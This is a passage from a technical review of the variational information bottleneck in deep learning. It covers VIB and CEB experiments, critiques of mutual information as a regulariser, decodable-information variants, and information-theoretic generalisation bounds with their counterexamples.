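On MNIST, the network that Alemi and colleagues trained with VIB reached a test error of 1.13% at β = 0.001. The same architecture had an error of 1.38% without regularisation and 1.34% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also tested two methods that discourage overconfident predictions, and got 1.36% with the confidence penalty and 1.40% with the other. But the paper that introduced the confidence penalty had reported 1.17%, the best published result for a rival method, which is four more errors than VIB made on the 10,000 test images. Alemi and colleagues did not claim that VIB was the best regulariser, and said that showing this "would require much more experimentation".

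"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" also reports a test on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using features from an existing network. With β = 0.01, accuracy was 80.12% and Z carried about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, accuracy was 78.87% and Z carried over 10,000 bits. A version without noise reached 78.75%. The existing network's own classifier scored slightly higher than all three, at 80.4% on the same features. The paper attributes the shortfall to its settings or too little training.

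Alemi and colleagues also tested VIB against adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. They attacked 30 ImageNet photographs, aiming to get each one labelled "soccer ball". Every attack on the ordinary networks succeeded. Against the VIB network, 13 of the 30 missed the target label, though all 30 still made the network give a wrong label. The changes to the images also had to be nearly seven times as large as for the matching network without a bottleneck.

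Compression explained only part of the VIB networks' robustness on MNIST. A strong attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary and dropout networks to zero, but VIB networks stayed surprisingly accurate even when β was practically zero. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the function that a Gaussian encoder and its decoder compute together. Comparing a VIB network with an ordinary one therefore mixes the effect of the penalty with that of the architecture, and running the VIB network at β = 0 separates the two.

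### Changing the prior or the penalty

Most variants of VIB are attempts to tighten the upper bound. The simplest way is to learn the prior. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert, 2017) describes an early version that learns the prior's width and shape in each dimension. Fischer's VIB networks used a mixture of 240 Gaussians as the prior. A learned prior can move to where the representations are, so the network no longer has to bring them close to zero.

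The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), also Fischer's, gives each class its own prior. A small extra network, the backward encoder, takes the label y and outputs a distribution b(z|y). The penalty is the average divergence of p(z|x) from b(z|y), which is an upper bound on the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y). In the example with two classes at 2 and −2, the backward encoder can learn both distributions exactly, and the penalty drops from 2.32 nats to zero. Zero is correct here because Z carries no information about the input beyond its class. The backward encoder is used only to compute the penalty, so the trained network can classify new inputs without their labels.

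CEB's exact objective is equivalent to the original bottleneck objective. I(X;Z) is the sum of I(Y;Z) and the superfluous part, I(X;Z|Y), so a weight of β on all of I(X;Z) corresponds to a weight of β/(1 − β) on the superfluous part alone. A CEB weight of 1 is therefore the same as β = 0.5. Papers write this weight in different ways. Fischer multiplies the label term by γ, Fischer and Alemi multiply the superfluous term by e^(−ρ), and *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* puts β on the cross-entropy. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists several of these forms.

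Fischer and Alemi reduce the method to a recipe of a few lines. Add standard normal noise to the output f(x) of the last hidden layer, learn one mean vector m_y for each class, and add to the cross-entropy a multiple of

½ ‖f(x) − m_y‖²

With the noise fixed, the KL divergence reduces to this squared distance, so the information penalty pulls every example towards the centre of its class. This is a form of geometric compression.

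Fischer trained 60 networks on Fashion MNIST with the same encoder and decoder, changing only the objective and its weight. CEB was more accurate than VIB at every weight, which he credits to its tighter bound. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* suggests a related reason for CEB's advantage in an earlier version of his work, which is that CEB used more flexible distributions than the original VIB's fixed Gaussian. The 60-network comparison is a fairer test because VIB's prior was flexible too. At each weight, the two kinds of network had almost the same estimated I(X;Z), so the amount of information alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

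Another approach is to estimate I(X;Z) from the representations themselves. The nonlinear information bottleneck of Kolchinsky and colleagues adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's output and bases the estimate on the distances between the outputs for different inputs. Pairs that are far apart compared with the noise are easy to distinguish and raise the estimate. When the outputs form well-separated clusters, the estimate is exact, so for the two classes at 2 and −2 it would be close to the true 0.69 nats. However, a batch of 128 inputs requires comparing 16,384 pairs, whereas VIB computes 128 divergences. Kolchinsky and colleagues also advise starting with little noise, since heavy noise early in training can obscure the signal from the labels.

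In *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks*, Pichler, Colombo and colleagues (2022) estimate the distribution of Z with a mixture of Gaussians whose positions, shapes and weights adapt as the encoder changes. Their applications include fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, change the noise instead. Their network multiplies each unit's output by a random factor with an average size near 1, and learns how variable the factor should be for each input. If α(x) is the spread of the factor's logarithm, the penalty for an active unit is −log α(x) plus a constant, so more noise costs less. They capped α at 0.7, because letting the noise grow too large led to poor generalisation. (They also divide the penalty by the number of training examples. Their β = 1 on 50,000 images is equivalent to 0.00002 here.)

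Achille and Soatto's experiments are unusually direct tests of what the penalty removes. In one, each image contained a digit among 21 distracting fragments. At low β, information about the fragments passed through the network along with the digit. At higher β, the network dropped the fragments once its layers covered enough of the image to recognise them as clutter, and a map of the penalty was enough to locate the digit. In another experiment, they covered part of each CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit and trained a network to classify the photograph. They then trained a second network to read the digit from the first one's representation. As β rose, the second network got worse at reading the digit, while the first got better at classifying photographs. The penalty removed irrelevant information and accuracy improved, as expected from the theory. In natural data, irrelevant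 details are rarely so separate from relevant ones.

Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizable Information Bottleneck*, replace the penalty on I(X;Z). They train a second network, the critic, to tell the representations of training examples from those of examples outside the training set, and they penalise the main network when the critic can do this easily. This directly targets dependence on the training sample, which is closer to overfitting than the number of bits Z carries about an input.

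### Dropout, weight decay and noise at test time

Plain dropout also injects noise, and Achille and Soatto show that it is a special case of their layer in which the random factor is either zero or a constant. The designer sets one dropout rate for every input and every unit in the layer. VIB learns its noise, so it can add very little to a useful dimension and a lot to a useless one. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on small datasets, suspect that noise applied without regard to relevance makes it harder to learn from few examples. Dropout does limit information, though. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* proves that I(X;Z) is finite in networks with a Gaussian form of dropout, for a wide range of activation functions.

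Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the loss. It acts on the parameters and need not affect I(X;Z). In a network without noise, halving a layer's output leaves the mutual information unchanged because the halving is reversible. If the layer adds a fixed amount of noise, smaller weights reduce the information because they shrink the signal relative to the noise.

Many systems use the noise only in training. Fischer and Alemi switch it off at test time and pass the mean to the decoder, as do Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Alemi and colleagues mostly averaged over 12 draws, but found that setting the noise to zero made no noticeable difference to their robustness results. Using the mean is faster and gives the same answer every time. Strictly speaking, it also removes the bottleneck, because with σ = 0 the representation is a deterministic function of the input,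 and for continuous data its I(X;Z) can be infinite, however small the penalty was in training. The noise then affects the network only through the weights learned in training. A guarantee that depends on the noisy representation having a low I(X;Z) does not automatically apply to the noise-free network.

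## The view that mutual information is the wrong quantity to penalise

Critics of the bottleneck consider mutual information a poor measure of what a representation should discard, partly because I(X;Z) is infinite in a noise-free network. Their objections come from the mathematics of the objective, so more data or better optimisation would not remove them. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) even assumes that the designer knows the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which is the best case for training.

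### Infinite or constant information

Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and Z equals X. The first k binary digits of Z give k bits of information about X, and k has no limit, so I(X;Z) is infinite. Halving Z or passing it through tanh leaves I(X;Z) infinite, because both operations are reversible.

Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;Z) is also infinite in most deterministic networks, for almost every choice of weights. The inputs must be at least partly continuous, and the activation function must never go flat, which is true of tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU. Their proof divides the space of Z into cubes of side 1/m and records which cube Z falls in. The entropy of this record grows roughly as d · log m, where d is the number of directions in which Z can vary continuously. A continuous input starts with d above zero, and the activation function and almost every weight matrix keep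 it there. Because X determines Z, H(Z|X) stays at zero while the entropy of Z grows without limit as the cubes shrink.

Ordinary ReLU units output zero for every negative input, so they can map a whole region to one point and leave I(X;Z) finite. I(X;Z) is also finite when X has finitely many values, as in any training set. In these cases it changes only in jumps. If a network gives each of MNIST's 60,000 training images a different z, then I(X;Z) on the training set is log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits. A small change to the weights leaves the z values distinct, so I(X;Z) stays the same. The gradient of the penalty is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent cannot use it to reduce I(X;Z).

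One of Amjad and Geiger's examples shows both problems. Two ReLU units produce an output that is flat, then rises along a ramp, then is flat again, and the inputs lie in separate intervals. While the ramp lies in a gap between intervals, I(X;Z) is finite and doesn't change if the ramp shifts slightly. Once the ramp overlaps an interval, I(X;Z) is infinite.

The usual reply is to add noise, as VIB does. This makes I(X;Z) finite and lets it vary smoothly with the weights, but the answer then depends on the noise. If an encoder's output is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

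I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

For the same weights, the mutual information is 0.5 bits at a noise level of σ = 1, 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at σ = 0.01. With fixed noise, a network can also lower the penalty just by shrinking its outputs. Amjad and Geiger therefore recommend tying the noise level to the scale of the representation.

A low value can also arise in two ways. In a toy model from *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, examples scatter around the centre of their class and noise is then added to each. The superfluous information I(X;Z|Y) is low if the noise is strong or if the examples lie close to their centre, but the representations are tightly clustered only in the second case. With Gaussian scatter and noise, I(X;Z|Y) depends only on their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

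Discrete activations avoid the need for noise. A layer of d binary units carries at most d bits. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* studies small networks of this kind, though it warns that estimates of I(X;Z) may be unreliable even there. But discrete outputs bring back the jumps, so they are more useful for measuring information than for penalising it.

This objection does not apply to VIB during training, because its Gaussian encoder keeps I(X;Z) finite and its penalty has a usable gradient. The objection applies again once the noise is turned off, and it rules out penalising the exact I(X;Z) of an ordinary network.

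### Two encoders with the same information

Mutual information depends on which inputs share a value of Z, but not on where those values lie. In another example, adapted from Amjad and Geiger, the inputs fall into four equally common groups, and each of two encoders gives every group a different number.

| Group of inputs | Label | z from encoder A | z from encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
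| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both encoders have an I(X;Z) of 2 bits and an I(Y;Z) of 1 bit, so the exact bottleneck objective gives them the same loss at every β. With encoder A, a decoder only has to check whether z is above 1.5. With encoder B, the labels alternate along the line, and the best single threshold misclassifies a quarter of the inputs.

Each layer of an invertible network is a one-to-one relabelling of the input, so I(X;Z) is the same at every layer whatever the weights. Amjad and Geiger point out that such networks matched the best classifiers of the time. Since the invertible networks discarded no information, they must have succeeded by rearranging it.

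The objective also does not depend on how a network behaves just outside its data. Two networks can give identical outputs on every input that occurs, while one changes gradually in the gaps between groups of inputs and the other jumps right at a group's edge. The first will be more robust to small input distortions, but both have the same I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z).

In VIB, noise breaks the tie between the two encoders because it blurs neighbouring values of z. Confusing 0 with 1 is harmless under encoder A, where both have label 0, but causes errors under encoder B. VIB's prediction loss is therefore lower for A, although its penalty is the same for both if the noise is the same, because they use the same four positions. In the simplified version of CEB, where the penalty is half the squared distance from the class mean, the penalty is also lower for A (0.125, against 0.5 for B). Amjad and Geiger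 accept that VIB's bound, unlike I(X;Z), depends on where the representations lie and encourages compact ones. They conclude that VIB's good results come at least partly from these departures from the bottleneck principle rather than from the principle itself.

### Counting only what a decoder can use

A more thorough repair is to change the definition of information. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, first fix a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain architecture. They then measure usable information, an idea they take from Xu and colleagues:

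I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min over f in V of E[−log f(y|z)]

Usable label information is the reduction in prediction loss that the best decoder in V can achieve. It equals I(Y;Z) if V contains every possible decoder. When V is the family of logistic regressions on z, encoder A has 1 bit of usable label information for the four groups above, and encoder B has about 0.15 bits.

The compression term takes more care to define, because a classifier that outputs "cat" or "dog" can't reconstruct a photograph. Dubois and colleagues give the examples within each class arbitrary labels, for example by splitting the dogs at random into two groups. They measure how well a decoder in V can recover these labels from Z, and average over many splits. If no decoder in V does better than chance, none can tell one dog from another, so a decoder that classifies the training dogs correctly must also classify new dogs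 correctly.

The main theorem of Dubois and colleagues applies when labels are a function of the input. If a representation has the most usable label information possible and no usable information within any class, then every decoder in the family V that minimises the training loss also reaches the lowest expected loss that V allows. The ordinary bottleneck has no such result about generalisation. However, the theorem requires the usable information within classes to be exactly zero under the true data distribution, and a real encoder has to learn from a sample. Dubois and colleagues bound the error of estimating their objective from a sample, and the bound grows with the complexity of V.

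To train an encoder this way, they attach several classifiers with the same architecture to Z. One learns the real labels. The others, typically three or four, each learn a fixed, arbitrary labelling of the examples within each class. The encoder receives the gradients from these other classifiers with the sign reversed and multiplied by β, so it learns to prevent them from predicting the arbitrary labels from Z. This adversarial training can be hard to optimise, and it works well only if something stops the representations from growing without limit.

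In their main test, Dubois and colleagues trained an encoder, froze it, and trained a new classifier on top. To find the worst case, they also searched for a classifier that fits the training data but does as badly as possible on the test data. The table shows the test losses.

| Regulariser on the encoder | Worst-case classifier | Average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
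| Noise only (β = 0) | 8.61 | 4.34 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| VIB | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, larger decoder family | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Decodable bottleneck, matching family | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Compressing against a larger decoder family than the one in use gave worse results than compressing against the matching one. Mutual information is the limiting case, with no restriction on the decoder, so this result supports the critics. However, the set-up favours the decodable bottleneck, because the experimenters trained the encoder and classifier separately, avoided other regularisers, and measured performance by log loss. In standard classification, the method did slightly worse than dropout. The comparison with VIB is also imprecise, because nobody knows which family of decoders suits VIB's representations.

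The same measure can also be computed for networks trained without this penalty. Across 562 convolutional networks that all fitted their training data, usable information within classes had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the generalisation gap in accuracy. The best alternative measure in the experiment, based on how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights, had a correlation of 0.39. Using a larger decoder family than the matching one gave a slightly higher correlation (0.48), which the theory does not predict.

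### When the input determines the label

When the label is a function of the input, the curve of best trade-offs is a straight diagonal followed by a flat line. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove this by constructing, for every point on the diagonal, an encoder that outputs the correct label with probability α and a constant otherwise.

In the earlier example with eight values, where Y is the first of three bits, let Z be the first bit with probability α and a blank otherwise. Z then carries α bits about the label. It also carries exactly α bits about the input, because it depends on the input only through the label. No encoder can lie above the diagonal, so all of these are optimal trade-offs. With the best decoder, the loss is

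1 − α + βα = 1 − (1 − β)α

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at one end unless β = 1, in which case every α gives the same value. No value of β uniquely selects an intermediate encoder, such as the one with half a bit.

Kolchinsky and colleagues propose fixing this by squaring the penalty, so that the loss is the prediction loss plus β × I(X;Z)². For the same encoders, the loss is then 1 − α + βα², which has its minimum at α = 1/(2β) when β is above 0.5.

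| β | Best I(X;Z) with the ordinary penalty | Best I(X;Z) with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.75 | 1 bit | 0.67 bits |
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 2 | 0 bits | 0.25 bits |

Squaring I(X;Z) works because each extra bit adds a larger penalty than the one before, while its benefit stays the same. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* proves that any increasing, strictly convex function of I(X;Z) has this effect, and gives the exact β for each level of compression when the shape of the curve is known. A very steep exponential can be used to target a chosen level. In tests, it kept I(X;Z) close to 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions in six categories, over a range of β.

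The problem also appears in trained networks. On MNIST, Kolchinsky and colleagues penalised a direct estimate of I(X;Z) in networks with a two-dimensional noisy bottleneck, keeping the best of 20 runs at each β. They found only three kinds of solution. At β = 0 the representation carried about 8 nats. With a small positive β it carried 2.3 nats, just enough to identify the digit, and above about β = 0.45 it carried no information. The exact theory puts this last change at β = 1, and Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation and approximations. With the squared penalty, the digit clusters merged gradually as β increased, from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

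The squared penalty controls how much information a representation keeps, but not which information. One solution with three clusters put the digit 1 alone, the digit 7 alone and the other eight digits together, and other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. Any grouping into clusters of the same sizes has nearly the same loss, because mutual information does not depend on which classes resemble each other. The encoder that discards its input at random is just as good by this standard.

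The ordinary penalty has the same problem when the labels are slightly noisy. If the labels are within a small ε of being a function of the input, every solution for β between 0 and 1 lies within about −ε log ε of the corner. The result also conflicts with the idea that successive layers trade prediction for compression. In a network with no training errors, every layer must carry all the label information in the training set, so layers can differ only in I(X;Z). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw a stricter trade-off, but on a task whose labels they had deliberately softened.

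Someone who wants a regulariser can best reply that the corner is the right target, because a representation there has all the label information and nothing superfluous. Kolchinsky and colleagues agree that the ordinary penalty is a robust way to find it, since any β between 0 and 1 will do. Compressing past the corner means giving up label information. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) strengthens this reply with a theorem that also covers noisy labels. Once a representation keeps all the label information, a separate compressor acting on it can reach the best trade-off for every β, so the encoder need not depend on β. In the eight-value example, the encoder could learn the first bit once, and a later step could blank it out as often as required.

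VIB as trained only partly shares the problem. If its encoder places two classes at m and −m, the penalty contains ½m², so each step further apart increases the penalty by more than the last, while the gain in prediction shrinks as the overlap disappears. The best m therefore falls gradually as β rises, even though the label is a function of the input. The Gaussian prior has much the same effect as squaring. But Wu and colleagues, and Fischer and Alemi, found that VIB and CEB networks can still collapse abruptly with a small change in β.

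### Repairing the penalty or replacing it

The critics therefore dispute why VIB works more than whether it works. Its noise, prior and limited decoder help it avoid the worst failures of the exact objective. If its usefulness comes from those features, tightening the bound on I(X;Z) is the wrong way to improve it. Amjad and Geiger suggest designing regularisers directly for the properties a classifier needs, such as tight, well-separated clusters and tolerance of noise.

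*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2024) replaces I(X;Z) with a description length, the number of bits needed to describe the representations of the training and test examples together, using a code that must treat the two sets alike. Because the description may be approximate, its length stays meaningful for continuous representations without noise, and tight clusters take few bits to describe. Westphal and colleagues likewise cite as an advantage that their synergy-based measure avoids infinite values.

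Other penalties can reproduce one of the bottleneck's clearest successes, Achille and Soatto's test with irrelevant digits laid over photographs. Dubois and colleagues ran a similar test with their own penalty. As β rose, classifiers from the chosen family identified the overlaid digits less accurately, and the networks generalised better. The benefit of discarding a distraction therefore does not depend on penalising mutual information.

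## Does low mutual information guarantee a small generalisation gap?

Low mutual information I(X;Z) can guarantee a small generalisation gap if the encoder does not depend on the training set. But if the encoder is trained on that set, as in almost every use of the bottleneck penalty, low mutual information guarantees nothing by itself. This answer rests on several bounds that researchers have proved or proposed since 2010. Such a bound keeps the gap below a quantity that shrinks as I(X;Z) falls. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous because it holds for every network.

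### The bounds of 2010 and 2018

The theorem that Tishby and Zaslavsky borrowed from Shamir, Sabato and Tishby counts the values that Z can take. The same 2010 work contains a version with mutual information in it. As Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, restate it, the error in estimating I(Y;Z) from n examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

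C · √(I(X;Z) · log(1/δ)) · (log n)/√n

plus a term of order (log n)/√n. This holds for every encoder at once, including one trained on the same n examples. The price is in C, which is larger than 1/p(x_min), where p(x_min) is the probability of the rarest input. If all inputs are equally likely, C is larger than the number of possible inputs.

Ignoring logarithms, the bound is below ε only when n exceeds C² · I(X;Z)/ε². In the 2017 experiment with 4,096 equally likely patterns, C is above 4,096, so even with I(X;Z) at 1 bit, guaranteeing an error below 1 bit would require about 17 million examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues explain that the number is so large because the theorem requires a sample in which even the rarest input appears many times. Such a sample leaves almost no unseen inputs to generalise to.

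Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, bound the gap in the cross-entropy loss itself. Leaving out a smaller term, their inequality is

gap ≤ A · √I(X;Z) · (log n)/√n + B/√n + D/√n

Here I(X;Z) is the mutual information on the training inputs, which an experimenter can compute. D measures how far the decoder's predictions are from the label frequencies in the training set, and is zero when they match. But A again contains 1/p(x_min), and B contains 2|Z|/e, where |Z| is the number of values Z can take.

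The term in |Z| makes the bound too loose to be useful for most networks. A layer of ten on/off units has 1,024 possible values. With 50,000 examples, this term alone comes to 3.4 nats, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a log loss of only 2.3 nats. Each additional unit doubles the term. Lowering I(X;Z) doesn't help, because the term does not depend on it.

Vera and colleagues use the bound to motivate a penalty on the square root of I(X;Z), whereas Kolchinsky and colleagues penalise its square. With the square root, each extra bit adds less to the penalty than the one before, so when the input determines the label, the best encoder keeps either all the label information or none of it. Vera and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error rate, and this limit rises as I(X;Z) falls.

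### The 2019 conjecture

In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and co-authors proposed a bound without the number of inputs or the size of Z. Kawaguchi and colleagues restate it as

gap ≤ √( (2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n )

The reasoning behind it starts from a standard result. If a learner chooses from F rules fixed in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the gap in error rate is at most √((ln F + ln(2/δ))/2n) for every rule. Suppose Z has about 2^I(X;Z) values that matter. There are then 2^(2^I(X;Z)) ways to assign them two labels, so ln F is 2^I(X;Z) up to a constant factor.

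For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these values.

| I(X;Z) in bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 3.2 |

The bound is vacuous from just under 17 bits upward. Alemi and colleagues got their best MNIST results with networks that had between 10 and 100 bits by the VIB estimate, so even if the conjecture were true, it would be informative only at the bottom of that range.

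It is not true as stated. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found an error in the counting step, even for a fixed encoder. A variable with an entropy of H bits need not behave as if it had 2^H values. Suppose one value has a probability of 99% and the other 1% is spread evenly over about 2^92 values. The entropy is only 1 bit. A learner soon gets 99% of cases right, but if the labels of the rare values are arbitrary, it would need impossibly many examples to do much better. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that roughly 2^(6H/ε)/ε² examples are enough to keep the gap below ε, and that some distributions need at least 2^((H−1)/ε). So the number of examples needed does grow exponentially with the number of bits, as Tishby suggested, but it also grows exponentially with the precision required.

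The conjecture has a worse problem when the encoder is trained. The counting argument requires a list of rules fixed before the sample is drawn, but after training, which inputs share a value of Z can depend on the sample.

### An encoder that memorises the labels

Suppose there are two equally common classes, the input fully determines the label, and there are far more possible inputs than training examples. The encoder stores the training inputs and their labels in a table. It outputs the stored label for any input in the table and 0 for any other input. The decoder copies the encoder's output.

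| | Training set | New data |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z) | 1 bit | Almost 0 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) | 0 | Almost 0 |
| Error rate | 0% | 50% |

This example completes the counterexample of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, who specify the encoder only on the training inputs and conclude that the test error can be large. Here the encoder also maps all inputs outside the training set to 0, which puts the test error at chance. For 1 bit of mutual information and 50,000 training examples, the conjecture allows a gap of at most 0.0075, but the actual gap is 0.5.

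The bottleneck objective offers no protection here. On the training set, this encoder keeps all the label information and nothing superfluous, so it has the lowest possible loss for every β between 0 and 1. Penalising I(X;Z|Y) instead of I(X;Z) makes no difference, since I(X;Z|Y) is already zero. Nor would it help to measure the information on new data, where the encoder looks even more compressed. (The 2010 theorem survives only because it asks for so many examples that the table would contain practically every input.)

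The example refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. Fischer's networks with a bottleneck, for instance, failed to memorise random labels. A useful bound would have to account for whatever prevented this memorisation. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning the compressed features without labels, which removes the table of labels from the encoder.

### Adding the complexity of the encoder

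Kawaguchi and colleagues prove two theorems, one for an encoder that does not depend on the training set and one for an encoder that does. Both assume a bounded loss and, in their basic form, finitely many possible inputs. In Theorem 1 the encoder is fixed independently of the training set and only the decoder learns from it. With high probability,

gap ≤ G₃ · √( (I(X;Z|Y) · ln 2 + G₂) / n ) + G₁/√n

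where G₁, G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically as n increases. Compared with the conjecture, I(X;Z) has come down from the exponent. Going from 10 to 20 bits multiplies the leading term by about 1.4 instead of 32. The theorem also replaces I(X;Z) with the superfluous information, which can be zero even for a perfect classifier.

The proof uses a typical set, a collection T of values of Z that together have nearly all the probability.

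1. Split the gap into the part from inputs whose z lies in T and the part from all other inputs.
2. Choose T so that, for each label, z falls outside it with a probability of order 1/√n. Because the loss is bounded, those inputs add only about that much to the gap.
3. Inside T, the gap arises because n examples do not fall on the values of Z in exactly the expected proportions. A result on multinomial counts limits this effect to the order of √(ln|T|/n).
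4. T has at most about 2^(I(X;Z|Y) + c) members for some constant c. Taking the logarithm turns the exponential into a linear term.

Theorem 2 covers an encoder φ trained on the same set S, and adds the encoder complexity I(φ;S). This is the mutual information between the trained encoder and the whole training set. It is an average over all the training sets that the source could have produced, so it describes a training procedure and not a single run. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

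gap ≲ √( (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n )

To prove it, Kawaguchi and colleagues construct a list of about 2^(I(φ;S) + c) encoders that does not depend on the sample but very probably contains the trained encoder. Theorem 1 applies to each encoder on the list. Requiring it to hold for all of them at once introduces the logarithm of the list's length into the bound, which is where I(φ;S) comes from.

The bound no longer guarantees a small generalisation gap for the memorising encoder. The encoder's I(X;Z|Y) is close to zero, but every training input with label 1 can be recovered from its table. Its complexity is therefore several bits per training example, which puts the bound above 1.

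The inequality holds at every layer, so the layer with the smallest right-hand side gives the tightest bound. At the input, the encoder has no complexity because it does nothing, but I(X;Z|Y) includes everything about the input that the label doesn't imply. Deeper in the network, I(X;Z|Y) never increases, while the complexity never decreases because the encoder includes more of the trained weights. At the output, only the complexity of the whole network is left. Kawaguchi and colleagues found in experiments that the sum of the two terms predicted the gap better than either I(X;Z) or I(X;Z|Y) alone.

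Kawaguchi and colleagues also handle the case where mutual information is infinite. They round the representation into bins, use the finite information of the rounded version in the bound, and add twice the largest change in loss that rounding can cause. Wider bins lower the information but increase the added term, so nobody can improve the bound at will by changing the bin width. Information-plane measurements include no such term to offset the effect of wider bins.

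As regularisers, VIB and CEB act directly on only one of the bound's two terms, I(X;Z|Y). Neither loss contains the other term, the encoder complexity I(φ;S), and the theorem allows it to rise as the penalty lowers I(X;Z|Y). Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control the generalisation gap, "although it is not the only or necessary way".

### Frozen pretrained encoders

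Theorem 1 fits well with the common practice of taking an encoder that someone else trained on a large public dataset, freezing it, and training a small classifier on top with n examples of a new task. If the new examples come from outside the pretraining data, the encoder is independent of them and its complexity term is zero. The bound then depends only on the superfluous information, so a frozen encoder that discards more irrelevant detail has a better guarantee. If the pretraining data included the new task's examples, the encoder is not independent of them and the theorem does not apply.

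A penalty on I(X;Z) has no effect when the encoder is frozen, because I(X;Z) is then fixed. To use one, the engineer has to add a trainable bottleneck layer on top, which counts as part of a learned encoder. The layer's complexity is probably small if it has few weights. Updating the pretrained weights brings back the full complexity term, though Kawaguchi and colleagues expect it to be lower than for a network trained from scratch, since much of the encoder still comes from other data.

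Theorem 1 limits only the gap, so it holds for a frozen encoder with random weights just as it does for a good one.

### Objections to the linear bound

Sefidgaran and colleagues examined the factors G₁, G₂ and G₃ and concluded that the bound is weaker than it looks. In Theorem 2, the counterpart of G₂ contains two further entropies, H(Z|X,Y) and H(φ|S). Adding them to the mutual informations gives

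I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y)

I(φ;S) + H(φ|S) = H(φ)

So the bound in effect depends on the entropy of the representation and the entropy of the encoder. This matters most for VIB, which lowers I(X;Z|Y) by adding noise. Noise also raises H(Z|X,Y), so the sum of the two, H(Z|Y), need not fall. In the earlier example, where Z is the first of three bits with an 11% chance of a flip, the superfluous information is zero, but H(Z|Y) is half a bit, all of it noise.

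Kawaguchi and colleagues partly answer this objection in their paper. They note that H(Z|X,Y) is zero for a deterministic encoder, which most networks use after training, and close to zero when the noise is small. When it is zero, I(X;Z|Y) equals H(Z|Y), so the objection changes only the name of the quantity. The objection still holds for an encoder that stays noisy in use. The same answer works for H(φ|S) only if the training procedure always returns the same encoder from the same data.

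Sefidgaran and colleagues also question whether the encoder complexity, I(φ;S), stays bounded as n grows. Kawaguchi and colleagues state their main rate, which uses I(X;Z|Y) alone, for fixed encoders, and their Theorem 2 includes I(φ;S), so this is more a limitation than an error. It is a serious limitation, because if every new example adds at least one bit to I(φ;S), then I(φ;S)/n does not shrink towards zero and the bound is vacuous for any sample size.

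The most damaging objection concerns G₃, which is built from about as many terms as Z has typical values, roughly 2^H(Z|Y). Sefidgaran and colleagues suspect that G₃ remains small only if the probabilities of those values decrease quickly enough. Otherwise, the constant G₃ would reintroduce the exponential that the proof removed.

A simple case supports them. Let X take 2^30 (about a billion) equally likely values, with labels assigned by coin flips, and let the encoder pass X on unchanged. The encoder is fixed, so Theorem 1 applies. A decoder that memorises 50,000 examples makes no training errors and is wrong on half of all new inputs. I(X;Z|Y) is about 29 bits, and √(29 · ln 2/50,000) is 0.02. The true gap is 0.5, so the G factors must supply the remaining factor of 25. They therefore cannot be the same modest constants for every dataset, which also follows from the lower bound that Hafez-Kolahi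 and colleagues proved. The linear rate describes how the bound behaves for one data source and one encoder as n grows. It does not show that halving the superfluous information at a given n lowers the bound by about 30%.

### Counting the bits for a whole set of examples

Sefidgaran and colleagues replace I(X;Z) with a description length. Their first bound uses the number of bits needed to encode the network's predictions for n training examples and n new ones. The code must treat the two sets alike, but it may use the inputs and the true labels. If the network has memorised its training examples, the message must record which examples those were, which takes many bits. If the description length is R nats, the expected gap in error rate is at most √(2R/n).

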